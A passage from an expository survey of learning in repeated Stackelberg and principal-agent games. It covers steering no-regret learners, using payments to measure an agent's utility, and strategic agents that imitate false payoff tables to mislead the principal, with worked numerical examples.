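| Outcome | Principal | Agent in game 1 | Agent in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Give | 0 | 0 | 1 |
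| Top, Keep | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Give | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Keep | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, the agent always prefers Keep, so the principal should play Bottom and earn 0.1. In game 2, the agent prefers Give against Top and Keep against Bottom. The principal's best commitment is then an even mixture of Top and Bottom, which makes Give a best response and earns 0.5.

The argument goes as follows:

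1. Suppose the principal's method succeeds in game 1 against an agent that always plays Keep. The principal earns 0.1 from each round of Bottom and nothing from Top, so it must play Top in only a vanishing share of rounds.
2. Now suppose the agent in game 2 also always plays Keep. The principal sees the same responses as in game 1, so it behaves the same way.
3. It therefore plays Bottom almost all the time. Keep is the agent's best response to Bottom, so the agent has almost no regret.
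4. The principal earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5.

An agent that always plays Keep is not a no-regret learner, because it would do badly in game 2 if the principal always played Top. In the proof, the agent therefore tracks how much the principal has lost by playing Top instead of Bottom. If the loss exceeds √(T·g), where g is the regret of the principal's method in game 1, the agent switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. In a long game, this threshold is far above g, so the principal's method will rarely lose that much. It is also far below T, so the agent's average regret still goes to zero.

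This proves the theorem that, for every method the principal might use, some no-regret learner makes the principal lose a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The theorem holds even if the principal knows that the agent has one of these two payoff tables. If the principal knew which one, it could steer the agent in either game, so the obstacle is learning the payoffs.

The agent in the proof is unusual because it knows the length of the game and how much regret the principal's method has. It also needs a very long game before its regret is small. With a trillion rounds and g equal to a million, it tolerates ten billion rounds of Top, or 1% of the game. With a million rounds and g equal to 1,000, it would tolerate more than 300,000, nearly a third of the game. The principal could tell the two games apart much more easily with a multiplicative-weights agent. If the principal opened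 with some rounds of Top, that agent would drift towards Give in game 2 and towards Keep in game 1.

A stronger regret guarantee for the agent can also help the principal. An agent with no adaptive regret has low regret over every stretch of rounds as well as over the whole game. If the principal plays Top for a long block, such an agent must switch to Give in game 2 before the block ends, even if the block is a tiny share of the game. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite a theorem from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) that the principal can learn to steer these agents. The principal can also get around the impossibility by paying the agent.

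### Reading payoffs from the agent's updates

If the principal knows something about how the agent updates its behaviour, it can explore for a while, estimate the agent's payoffs and then commit. An approximate estimate is enough if the principal tightens its constraints to allow for the error, as described earlier. This margin plays the same role as the distance d in the worked game. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that the principal's average loss goes to zero as long as the share of rounds spent exploring also goes to zero and the estimate is good enough.

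In the first of two examples, the agent has two actions, and after each round it shifts its probabilities towards the action that would have done better against the principal's last commitment. Suppose the agent in the worked game plays Right with a probability of 60%, and this falls to 55% after the principal commits to p = 0.7. The principal learns that Left is better at 0.7, so the switching point must be lower. It can therefore bisect as if the agent were best-responding, using one round per query. If the principal has more than two actions, it can bisect between each pair of them and reconstruct the boundary from the results. Whether a similar method works when the agent has more than two actions is an open question.

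The second example is a family of rules called mirror ascent, which includes multiplicative weights. The principal knows the exact rule and its step size. Under multiplicative weights, the log-odds of Right rise each round by the step size times the agent's gain from Right over Left. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the agent starts with equal probabilities. After one round of Down, it plays Right with probability 52.5%. The log-odds have risen by 0.1, so b, the gain from Right under Down, is 1. One round of Up then reveals a in the same way.

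If the updates are noisy, perhaps because the agent adds noise to hide its payoffs, the principal repeats each pure action many times and averages the updates. For an agent whose regret is of order √T, choosing the best exploration time limits the principal's regret to order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

Both examples work only if the principal sees the agent's probabilities, not just the action it draws from them. A principal who saw only the actions would need over a thousand rounds to distinguish 52.5% from 50% with any confidence, and the agent's probabilities would keep changing in the meantime.

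### Queries against an agent with a long memory

A mean-based agent creates a different problem. It responds to the average of the past, so the principal can query a commitment only by moving that average. Suppose a fictitious-play agent in the worked game has seen an average p of 0.1 over t rounds. To find out how it responds to 0.9, the principal has to play Up for s more rounds, where

```
(0.1t + s) / (t + s) = 0.9        which gives s = 8t
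```

After 100 rounds, this takes another 800, bringing the total to 900. Going back to 0.1 by playing Down multiplies the total by nine again. Ten such moves, starting from round 100, would take about 350 billion rounds.

Queries that are close together take far fewer rounds. In the worked game, the principal can still bisect at one round per query. It starts with p = 1/2, plays Up to bring the average to 3/4, then plays p = 3/8 to bring it to 5/8, and so on. This works because the distance to the next query halves each time, while the principal's influence on the average shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

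The difficulty is serious when the principal has to check mixed strategies that are far apart. In the earlier construction with four principal actions, a valuable region was hidden at one of six corners, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), where the last two probabilities had to sum to less than 0.01. When the principal moves from one corner to another, at least half of its past play is on the wrong actions. Reducing that share to 0.01 takes until the total number of rounds is about 50 times what it was before the move. Checking all six corners takes six queries against a best-responding agent, but against fictitious play the five moves between corners multiply the number of rounds by about 50⁵, which is more than 300 million.

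Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli show that in some games the principal can learn the optimal commitment in polynomial time against any agent without swap regret, but needs exponential time against a mean-based agent. The game with 1,200 rounds suggests why. After 300 rounds of Down, an agent without swap regret could keep playing Right for about 100 rounds of Up, but would then have to switch to Left almost immediately. The fictitious-play agent takes 900 rounds of Up to switch.

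### Searching in small steps

In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang respond to this exponential complexity by giving the principal an easier goal. A commitment is an (ε, δ)-approximate local Stackelberg commitment if no other commitment within distance δ would earn the principal more than εδ extra against a best-responding agent. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities.

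With ε and δ both 0.1 in the worked game, the principal compares p with values up to 0.05 away and ignores gains of up to 0.01. Both p = 1/2 and p = 1 then count as approximate local optima. Neither p = 0.4 nor p = 0.52 does, because the principal could gain 0.05 by moving up from 0.4 and almost 2 by moving back from 0.52 to 1/2. In security games, unlike in this game, every local optimum earns the principal as much as the global optimum.

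The principal moves the average of its past commitments in small steps:

1. It plays anything for a while, until the agent's tolerance for inferior actions is small.
2. It moves the average towards the best commitment in its current estimate of the region it is in. If the agent's response changes, the principal has crossed a boundary. It goes back, locates the boundary by bisection and adds it to the estimate.
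3. When it can gain no more than εδ within the region, it looks for all the regions nearby.
4. If one of them pays more, it moves there and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

In step 3, a neighbouring region can be so thin that random search would take exponentially long to find it. The principal avoids sampling the full space by searching along the boundaries it has already found, and each new boundary removes one dimension from the search.

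The guarantee requires each region to contain a commitment that gives every principal action at least some minimum probability. No more than m regions may come close to any one commitment, where m is the number of principal actions, and the regions' boundaries must not be nearly parallel or bunched together. The agent's payoffs from different actions must also differ enough. Adding a little random noise to any payoff table makes the condition on boundaries hold with high probability, so the condition mainly excludes payoff tables whose boundaries line up by coincidence.

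The number of rounds is then at most a polynomial in the size of the game, multiplied by a factor of order exp(1/(εδ)). The exponential factor comes from the agent's memory. In round t, the principal can change the average by an amount of order 1/t, so its payoff from the average improves by only about εδ/t. The sum of these gains, like that of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the principal may need exponentially many rounds to gain a fixed amount.

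Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid needing exponentially many rounds in the worst case. They construct games in which a chain of about 1/ε small regions winds through the space of commitments, and each region gives the principal a slightly higher payoff than the one before. The only local optimum is at the end of the chain. The principal doesn't know the route, so it has to move the average along the whole chain, which takes at least exp(C/ε) rounds for some constant C.

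The general bound is huge even for modest accuracy. With ε and δ both 0.1, exp(1/(εδ)) is about 10⁴³. The lower bound applies only to games with at least 1/ε² agent actions and 1/ε⁵ principal actions, which for ε = 0.1 means 100 and 100,000. So a principal with only a few actions may be able to search much faster than the general bound suggests.

### Agents that forget

In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab and colleagues study agents that forget more quickly. Each agent forecasts the principal's commitment and best-responds to the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated if, for each action, the average forecast over the rounds in which the agent plays that action is close to the principal's average commitment in those rounds. For example, if an agent with calibrated forecasts plays Right in 1,000 rounds of the worked game and its average forecast in those rounds is 0.3, the principal's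 average p in them must also be about 0.3.

Haghtalab and colleagues require the agent's forecasts to be calibrated over every stretch of rounds, with an error that shrinks as the stretch gets longer. This adaptivity limits the number of rounds each query takes. When the principal moves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 and stays there, the agent has to catch up within a number of rounds that hardly depends on how long the principal played 0.1. The principal can therefore query the agent by repeating a commitment for a while and taking the most frequent response as the answer.

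They prove that the principal's best possible average payoff converges to the Stackelberg value. The principal can't earn more, because calibrated agents have no swap regret. To earn that much, it samples commitments at random to find the regions, optimizes within each region using repeated queries, and commits to a point safely inside the best one. This requires that the optimal region have some minimum size and that the principal know how quickly the agent's forecasts improve. Random sampling can still take exponentially many queries when the principal has many actions, as it did for Letchford and colleagues, so the result is mainly about what the principal can achieve in the long run. The result also assumes less about the agent than the earlier results on known update rules, since many forecasting methods are calibrated.

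An agent may also rely on past commitments even when it can see the current one. Hebbar and Langbort (2024), in *Responding to Promises*, give the example of a sceptical voter who judges a politician by past promises as well as the latest one. Their agents respond to a weighted average of the principal's current and past commitments, and make quantal-response mistakes. The principal meets a sequence of agents of different types. It knows every type's utility function and sees each agent's type after the round, so it only has to learn which types turn up.

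The principal can handle this memory by changing its commitment slowly, which keeps the average of past commitments close to the current one. Quantal responses help because a small difference between that average and the current commitment changes the agent's behaviour only slightly. If agents give equal weight to the last B commitments, the regret is of order √(BT), so the bound is 10 times larger for a memory of 100 rounds than for agents that respond only to the current round. If the weight of each past commitment shrinks by a factor γ per round, the regret is of order √(T/(1 − γ)). But if agents give equal weight to the entire past, as in fictitious play, the bound grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing.

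## Using payments to measure an agent's utility

When a principal only makes commitments, the agent's responses show which action it prefers. If the principal can also pay the agent for particular actions, it can learn how strong that preference is, because the agent takes an action it likes less only if the payment makes up the difference.

At p = 0.4 in the worked game, the agent gets 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left. If the principal promises it money for playing Left, it switches to Left once the payment exceeds 0.2. The principal can find this threshold by bisection:

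```
payment for Left   0.5    0.25   0.125   0.1875   0.21875   0.203125
response           Left   Left   Right   Right    Left      Left
```

After ten offers, the principal knows the threshold to within 0.001. The agent accepts six of them, so the principal pays about 1.6 in total. The principal also loses 2 each time the agent accepts, because it prefers the agent to play Right.

The threshold equals 0.6b − 0.4a, where a is the agent's gain from Left under Up and b is its gain from Right under Down. The principal can measure each gain separately with pure commitments. Under Down, the agent switches to Left at a payment of b, and under Up, it switches to Right at a payment of a. Payments therefore determine the scale of the agent's utility, which cannot be learned from its responses alone.

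The scale of the agent's utility matters once the principal can pay. If the agent has gains (1, 1), a principal that commits to playing Up with probability p above 1/2 must pay 2p − 1 to keep the agent playing Right. The principal then earns 2 + p − (2p − 1) = 3 − p, which is less than the 2.5 it earns from the even mixture without paying. An agent with gains (0.25, 0.25) has the same response map, but the principal can commit to Up, pay this agent 0.25 to play Right, and earn 2.75.

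Payments also avoid the exponential lower bound for exact agents. In that construction, a hidden action is attractive only near one corner, which depends on an unknown set S of the principal's actions. Suppose the principal commits to a single action i and offers a payment of 1 for taking the hidden action. The agent's best alternative is worth exactly 1, and the payment makes the hidden action worth slightly more than 1 if i is in S and slightly less otherwise. With 20 principal actions, 20 such queries reveal S, whereas with commitments alone the principal might have to check 184,756 corners.

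### If money is not worth the same everywhere

These measurements assume that utility is additive in money, which means that the agent maximizes its utility plus the payment. One unit of money is then always worth one unit of utility.

Suppose instead that each unit of money is worth k units of utility, and the principal doesn't know k. The thresholds then reveal only the gains divided by k. The principal can still predict how this agent will respond to payments, but it can't tell how much the agent cares. A poor agent that cares a lot may have the same threshold as a rich agent that cares little.

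The principal can make worse mistakes if the agent's value for money is not proportional to the amount. Suppose the agent in the worked game values a payment of y at √y. It then switches to Left for 0.16 at p = 0.3 and for 0.04 at p = 0.4. Under the additive model, the threshold falls along a straight line as p rises, so the principal would conclude that it reaches zero at p = 0.433, when it actually does so at p = 0.5. A third measurement at p = 0.2 would reveal the error, because the agent requires 0.36 to switch and the straight line gives 0.28.

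### Searching for the smallest sufficient payment

Much of the research on payments leaves out the principal's commitments, so the principal influences the agent only by paying it. For example, a health provider might pay patients to take their medication. The provider sees whether they take it but not how much they mind the side effects.

Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, study this problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a player learns by trial which of several options gives the highest average reward. The agent has n actions and knows its reward from each. The principal doesn't know the agent's rewards, and it also has to learn its own average rewards from noisy observations. In each round, the principal offers a payment for one action, and the agent plays whichever action gives it the highest total of reward and payment.

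The smallest payment that makes the agent choose an action is the agent's highest reward minus its reward from that action. Here is an example with three actions:

| Action | Agent's reward | Principal's average reward | Smallest sufficient payment | Principal's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The principal should pay for the second action. In general, its best choice is the action with the largest sum of the two players' rewards. The agent ends up with 0.8, as it would without payments, and the principal keeps the rest of the sum.

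The method goes as follows in a game of T rounds:

1. For each action, the principal bisects the range of possible payments, from 0 to 1, for about log₂ T rounds.
2. It takes the upper end of the remaining range and adds 1/T, so that the agent strictly prefers the action.
3. For the rest of the game, it uses a standard bandit algorithm to choose which action to pay for, and counts its reward minus the payment as the result.

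The principal then overpays by at most 2/T per round, or 2 over the whole game. With a million rounds, the search takes 20 rounds per action.

Regret now means how much less the principal earns than it would by always paying the smallest amount that gets the agent to choose the best action. Scheid and colleagues prove that it is at most of order √(nT log T) when T is large. If the best action is clearly better than the others, a second bound grows only with log T. In the example with three actions and a million rounds, the second bound is about 5,300, or 0.005 per round. The searches for payments account for only about 100 of this. Most of the rest comes from noise in the principal's own rewards, which it would have to average out even if it knew the agent's rewards. Liu and Ratliff (2025) point out in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* that,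 for this reason, no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(nT).

If d features describe each action and both players' rewards are weighted sums of these features, the principal doesn't need a separate search for every action. Scheid and colleagues give a method for this case with regret of order d√T log T over T rounds, even if the available actions change from round to round.

They build on *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* by Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), where the principal can offer payments for all actions at once. Each choice the agent makes shows that the chosen action's reward plus payment was at least as high as any other's. The principal uses a linear program to find rewards that satisfy all these inequalities. In most rounds, it pays for the action that looks best, adding a safety margin to the payment it estimates the agent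 needs. Occasionally, it offers random payments to learn more.

Dogan and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(T log T), but Scheid and colleagues object that the bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. The proof relies on random offers that single out two actions while the payments for all the others happen to be low. Each additional action at least halves the proof's lower bound on the probability of such an offer.

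The bound also doesn't seem to fit the method as described. At the lowest permitted setting, the principal makes only about 50 random offers in a million rounds. The safety margin depends on the number of random offers, so it shrinks by only about a quarter between round 1,000 and round one million. Overpaying by that margin in nearly every round would make regret almost proportional to T.

### Agents who are still learning their rewards

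Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, study an agent that has to learn its own rewards while the principal tries to infer them, such as a patient who starts a new treatment without knowing how bad the side effects are. The agent sometimes chooses wrongly, so there may be no rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. The principal therefore looks for the rewards that minimize the total violation, the sum over all rounds of how far the chosen action fell short of the best one.

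Dogan and colleagues assume that in round t the agent errs with probability at most k√(log(2t)/t), for some constant k. With k = 1, this is about 23% in round 100 and 0.4% in round one million. They stress that the principal can start to learn only once the agent mostly chooses correctly, and that the principal must explore more often than the agent errs. Their regret bound over T rounds is only slightly better than no guarantee, at order T^(11/12) apart from logarithmic factors.

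Liu and Ratliff reduce this to order √T for the same kind of agent. They also question the assumption that the agent makes the best choice whenever it isn't exploring, since an agent that is still learning can't know which choice is best. Their agents instead choose by the average reward each action has given them so far.

This makes bisection harder, because the averages change as the agent plays. If the agent tries an action and has bad luck, a payment that was sufficient before no longer is. Liu and Ratliff's principal rules out poor actions over time, but still pays for them in some rounds to make later searches for the right payment easier. If the agent also explores at random, the principal repeats its searches several times, tests the payments it finds and keeps the most reliable ones.

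They also report a bound by Scheid and co-authors for agents whose regret stays low over every stretch of rounds with constant payments. The last column gives each bound for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| How the agent chooses | Regret bound grows with | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its rewards | √T | 1,000 |
| Goes by its averages | √T | 1,000 |
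| Makes the truly best choice, but sometimes explores | √T, improved from T^(11/12) | 1,000, improved from 316,000 |
| Goes by its averages, but sometimes explores | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Has low regret over every stretch | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

For agents that choose actions based on their averages, the principal's regret is measured against the best payment given what the agent currently believes. A principal with low regret may therefore still pay a lot to correct an agent's mistaken beliefs.

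### Why bisection fails against an agent with memory

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues assume much less about how the agent learns. The agent can use any no-regret algorithm whose total regret never exceeds C√T for some constant C. It chooses each action before seeing that round's payments, so it has to rely on past ones.

Bisection can fail badly against such an agent. Suppose action A gives it 0.2 and action B gives it nothing. For 1,000 rounds the principal pays 1 for B and the agent plays B. For the next 1,000 rounds the principal pays nothing and the agent plays A. The agent has earned 1,200. Playing A throughout would have earned it 400 and playing B throughout 1,000, so its regret is −200. It could then play B without payment for another 4,000 rounds before its regret rose to zero. A principal watching those 4,000 rounds would wrongly conclude that the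 agent likes B at least as much as A.

### A zero-sum game with the agent's utility as its solution

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the payments as the principal's moves in a zero-sum game. The principal chooses a payment between 0 and 2 for each action, and the payments must average 1 across the actions. The agent tries to maximize its utility plus the payment, and the principal tries to minimize the same sum.

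Shift the agent's utilities so that they also average zero, which doesn't affect its choices. The principal's only optimal strategy is then to pay

```
payment for action j  =  1 − u_j        u_j = the agent's utility from action j
```

With these payments, every action is worth exactly 1 to the agent. Because the total is fixed, any other payments would make some action worth more than 1, and the agent could choose that action. The solution of the game is therefore 1 minus the agent's utility function.

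The principal can reach this solution without knowing the utilities. After each round, it lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how likely the agent was to play it, then raises all payments equally to bring the average back to 1. In the worked game at p = 0.4, the shifted utilities are −0.1 for Left and 0.1 for Right, so the payments should settle around 1.1 and 0.9. With a step size of 0.08 and an agent that responds at once, the game starts like this:

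| Round | Payment for Left | Payment for Right | Agent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Right |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 | Right |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.92 | Right |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Left |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.92 | Right |
| 6 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Left |

The payments keep alternating, and their averages approach 1.1 and 0.9. (The actual step size is smaller in longer games, so the error goes to zero.)

An agent with a long memory might keep playing Right well after round 4. The payment for Left would then keep rising and the payment for Right would keep falling, so each further round of Right would add more to the agent's regret until it had to switch. The payments would swing more widely, but their averages would still converge, because the principal's rule is also a no-regret algorithm and, by a standard result, the average strategies of two no-regret learners in a zero-sum game approach an equilibrium.

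To estimate the utilities to within ε, the principal needs a number of rounds of order

```
(n³ + C²n²) / ε²
```

where n is the number of agent actions. With two actions, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 120,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The principal doesn't need to see the agent's probabilities, since the method also works with high probability if it sees only the actions.

No method can avoid the factor C²/ε². An agent that acts on utilities that are wrong by ε adds at most εT to its regret over T rounds. If this is less than half its allowance of C√T, the principal can't distinguish it from an agent that really has those utilities. Learning the utilities to within ε therefore takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 in the example.

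Without payments, a principal facing an unknown no-regret learner may never learn enough to reach the Stackelberg value. The better result here comes partly from payments and partly from assuming that the agent's regret is at most C√T, a limit that the agent in the impossibility proof may exceed.

### Several agents, one measurement at a time

When there are several agents, each agent's utility may depend on the others' actions, so Zhang and colleagues measure one agent at a time while keeping the others' actions fixed. The principal sends each of the other agents a signal recommending an action and pays 2 for following it. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this payment exceeds anything an agent could gain by deviating. The principal sends the agent being measured a special signal and uses the zero-sum method on that agent. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the other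 agents' actions.

The signals keep an agent's past from interfering with its measurement. Without them, an agent could build up a large negative regret while the principal was paying it to cooperate, and then act arbitrarily when the principal tried to measure its utility. The method therefore assumes that the agent has low regret for each signal separately, which is more than ordinary no-regret learning requires. In a Stackelberg game, the principal's visible commitment could serve as the signal. The principal could measure the agent's utility once under each of the principal's actions, provided that the agent had low regret for each commitment separately.

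The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of combinations of all the agents' actions, and is again proportional to 1/ε². But M grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations and need 5,120 separate measurements. With ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound is about 25 trillion rounds before constant factors. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimize the exponents, so better methods may exist. However, any method needs a number of rounds that grows at least nearly in proportion to M, because the principal has to learn roughly M numbers per agent and sees only one combination of actions per round.

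### How much the principal pays

In the zero-sum method, the principal pays about 1 per round. Measuring one payoff difference in the worked game to within 0.01 therefore costs on the order of 120,000 units, compared with less than 2 for bisection with an exact agent. Much of this money doesn't affect the agent's choices, because they would be the same if the principal paid 0.5 less for each action. But payments can't be negative in this model, and the principal doesn't know in advance how far it can lower them.

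Zhang and colleagues prove that with several agents, the total payment can't always be much smaller than the number of rounds. In their example, one agent can make everyone else's choices irrelevant, and its utility is 1 unit higher when it does. The principal therefore has to pay that agent at least 1 in every round where it wants to learn anything about the others. This argument gives no useful limit for a single agent, so methods that pay less may exist for that case.

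The expense can be worthwhile if the principal uses what it learns for long enough. In the steering problem, the principal's utility depends on the agents' actions, and it wants to maximize that utility minus its payments. Zhang and colleagues' principal first estimates every agent's utility to within ε. It then uses a linear program to find the best plan of recommendations and payments under which no agent would gain by disobeying. It follows this plan for the rest of the game, adding slightly more than 2ε to each payment to cover its estimation errors. It also promises each agent a payment of 2 for following a recommendation when someone else doesn't, so that obeying is best whatever the others do. It never has to make this payment if everyone obeys.

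The best plan may include regular payments. In one example, two agents each choose X or Y. The first wants their choices to differ, the second wants them to match, and the principal wants above all to avoid both choosing X. The principal recommends the other three combinations equally often. When the second agent is told to play X, it can infer that the first will play Y, so it would rather play Y too. The principal therefore pays it 1 to follow the recommendation to play X, at an average cost of 1/3 per round. The payment has to depend on the recommendation as well as the action, or else the second agent would also choose X when told to play Y.

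Over T rounds, the principal's average payoff falls short of the best plan's by an amount of order T^(−1/4) times a polynomial in the size of the game. For a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03. Against some no-regret learners, the principal can't do noticeably better than this plan, even if it knows all their utilities from the start. It is an open question whether the principal could steer the agents without first learning their entire utility functions.

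### Paying with a share of the principal's own payoff

The principal may also pay the agent a share of the principal's own payoff. This can reveal how the agent weighs several objectives against each other.

Suppose a supplier cares about profit, with weight w, and about clean production, with weight 1 − w. It can use a standard process that gives it 4 units of profit and 2 of cleanliness, or a clean process that gives it 2 of profit and 3 of cleanliness. Its customer, the principal, earns 1 from the standard process and 5 from the clean one, and offers the supplier a share y of its earnings for using the clean one. The supplier accepts if

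```
w(2 + y) + 3(1 − w)  ≥  4w + 2(1 − w)        which means  y ≥ 3 − 1/w
```

If the supplier accepts an offer of 1, the principal learns that w is at most 1/2. If the supplier refuses, w is above 1/2. If w is above 1/3, the smallest accepted share determines w exactly. If w is 1/3 or less, the supplier uses the clean process even without a share, so the principal learns only that w is in this range. The share shows how the supplier trades profit against cleanliness, but it doesn't directly measure a utility difference, because a unit of profit is worth w to the supplier.

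The principal has to balance what it earns now against what it learns. Suppose it considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely. An offer of 2 is high enough for any supplier, so it earns the principal 3 for certain. An offer of 1 has a 50% chance of success and earns 2.5 on average. A principal that maximizes its expected payoff in the current round will offer 2 every time and learn nothing, because the supplier always accepts. If it offers 1 in the first round instead, it gives up 0.5 on average, but half the time it discovers that it can save 1 in every later round.

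## Agents who respond falsely to mislead the principal

In the worked game, an honest agent earns 0.5 per round once the principal has found the switching point and committed to p = 1/2. An agent can earn more if it plays Right only when p is at most 0.1. The principal then concludes that the switching point is 0.1 and commits to it. The agent earns 0.9 per round, and the principal earns 2.1 instead of 2.5.

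To keep this up, the agent sometimes has to play the worse action. At p = 0.25, for example, it plays Left and earns 0.25 instead of 0.75. It loses little overall because the principal's search is short. Over ten bisection queries, it earns 4.8 in total, while an honest agent would earn 5.5. After the search, it earns 0.4 more than an honest agent in every round, so it is ahead within two rounds.

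The principal cannot detect the lie, because an honest agent with gains of 0.9 from Left under Up and 0.1 from Right under Down would respond identically. Gan, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), call this imitative deception. The agent always responds as one particular other type would. Query algorithms that rely on exact best responses cannot guard against it.

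In the main example, rangers can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The rangers get 1 for catching the poacher in area 1 and 0.99 for catching him in area 2. They lose 1 if they miss him. A caught poacher loses 1. A type A poacher gets 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, while a type B poacher gets 1 from either.

Against a type A poacher, the rangers should patrol area 1 with probability 75%, which earns them 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, they should patrol both areas equally, which earns both sides 0. A type A poacher therefore imitates type B, because the rangers then patrol both areas equally and he earns 1 by attacking area 1, while they earn 0.

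Deception can also help the principal. In a prisoner's dilemma, the principal and the agent each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. An honest agent always defects, so the principal does too. If the agent acts as if it liked mutual cooperation best, the principal cooperates, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

### The best false payoffs

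An agent that can imitate any payoff table can mislead the principal in infinitely many ways. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find the table that is best for the agent to imitate by solving a few linear programs.

The principal's maximin value M is the most that it can guarantee itself however the agent responds. In the worked game, Left is always the worse response for the principal and earns it p, so M is 1, reached at p = 1. No lie can make the principal settle for less than M, since the principal could always commit to its maximin strategy instead. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the agent can lead the principal to any commitment and response that together give the principal at least M.

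For each of its own actions j, the agent therefore looks for the commitment that it would most like the principal to make:

```
maximize     Σᵢ xᵢ · V(i, j)
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢ · U(i, j) ≥ M
             Σᵢ xᵢ = 1   and every xᵢ ≥ 0
```

The agent then picks the action with the highest value. For Right in the worked game, the agent maximizes 1 − p subject to 2 + p ≥ 1, which gives p = 0 and a payoff of 1. For Left, it maximizes p subject to p ≥ 1, which gives p = 1 and also a payoff of 1. The agent thus has two equally good lies. If it pretends to prefer Left at every p above 0, the principal plays Down and earns 2, losing 0.5 per round. If it pretends to prefer Left everywhere, the principal plays Up and earns 1, losing 1.5 per round.

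The agent also needs a false payoff table that makes the principal choose the target. In the simpler case, it can build one as follows. For every action except the one it wants to play, it claims the negative of the principal's payoffs, as if it wanted to hurt the principal. For the action it wants to play, it claims payoffs that make this action best only where the principal earns no more than at the target. With a target of p = 0.1 and Right, this gives:

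| Claimed payoffs | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −1 | −1.9 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0.1 |

Left is then worth −p and Right is worth 0.1 − 2p, so the agent appears to switch at p = 0.1.

This construction works if the target gives the principal at least as much as the principal could guarantee itself against an agent that never played the target action. Otherwise, the principal might still prefer another commitment despite the agent's claimed hostility. For this case, Birmpas and colleagues have the agent threaten with only a subset of the other actions and claim that the rest are never best responses. The agent can compute the whole table in polynomial time.

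If the false table makes several commitments optimal for the principal, the agent cannot be sure that the principal will choose the one the agent wants. The agent can make that commitment the only optimal one by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff, unless two of the principal's actions tie for the principal's highest payoff against some agent action.

The agent can gain a lot by responding falsely. In a game based on one of their examples, an agent chooses whether to work for the principal, who decides whether to keep the proceeds or give them to the agent.

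| | Work | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Share** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

An honest agent works if the principal keeps the proceeds at most 99% of the time, so the principal earns 0.99 and the agent 0.01. If the agent instead acts as if quitting were worth 0.99, the principal can keep the proceeds only 1% of the time, so the agent earns 0.99 and the principal 0.01.

In a zero-sum game the agent cannot gain by lying, because honest responses already hold the principal to its maximin value. Gan, Guo and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, an attacker's best lie in a security game is to claim payoffs that make the game zero-sum, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*. The earlier game with two targets worth 0.5 and 1 is already zero-sum, so the attacker gains nothing by lying.

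### Agents who don't know the principal's payoffs

The agent needs the principal's payoffs to compute its best lie, but it may not know them. Chen and colleagues show that it can learn what it needs by experimenting on the principal. It claims one payoff table, sees which commitment the principal makes in reply, and then claims another. This works only if the principal believes that each table belongs to a different agent, as it might on a web platform where a customer can easily open new accounts. Chen and colleagues prove that the agent can find its best lie in polynomial time, with a polynomial number of experiments.

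In the worked game, two experiments are enough for the agent to find one of its best lies. The agent first claims to prefer Right whatever the principal does. The principal commits to Up, so the agent learns that the principal prefers Up to Down when the agent plays Right. Next, the agent claims to prefer Left under Up and to be indifferent under Down. The principal commits to Down, so the agent learns that the principal values the outcome (Down, Right) at least as much as any outcome in which the agent plays Left. This second claim is one of the agent's best lies because it earns the agent 1, the highest payoff in its true table.

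In larger games, the agent uses comparisons like these to learn how the principal's payoff changes with the commitment. It cannot always learn this fully, so it uses what it has learned to construct a strategically equivalent game and computes its lie in that game.

If the principal learns by querying the agent, the experiments may take a long time, because the agent has to act out each false table through an entire learning process before it sees the resulting commitment. The theorem also assumes that the agent can ask whether a particular commitment and response are optimal for the principal. It is an open question whether the agent can still learn efficiently if, when several commitments are optimal, it sees only the one the principal chooses.

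### A menu of commitments

The principal can make some lies unattractive by announcing in advance how it will treat each type. Gan and colleagues call this a policy. It lists a commitment for every type the agent might claim to be, along with the response the principal expects from that type.

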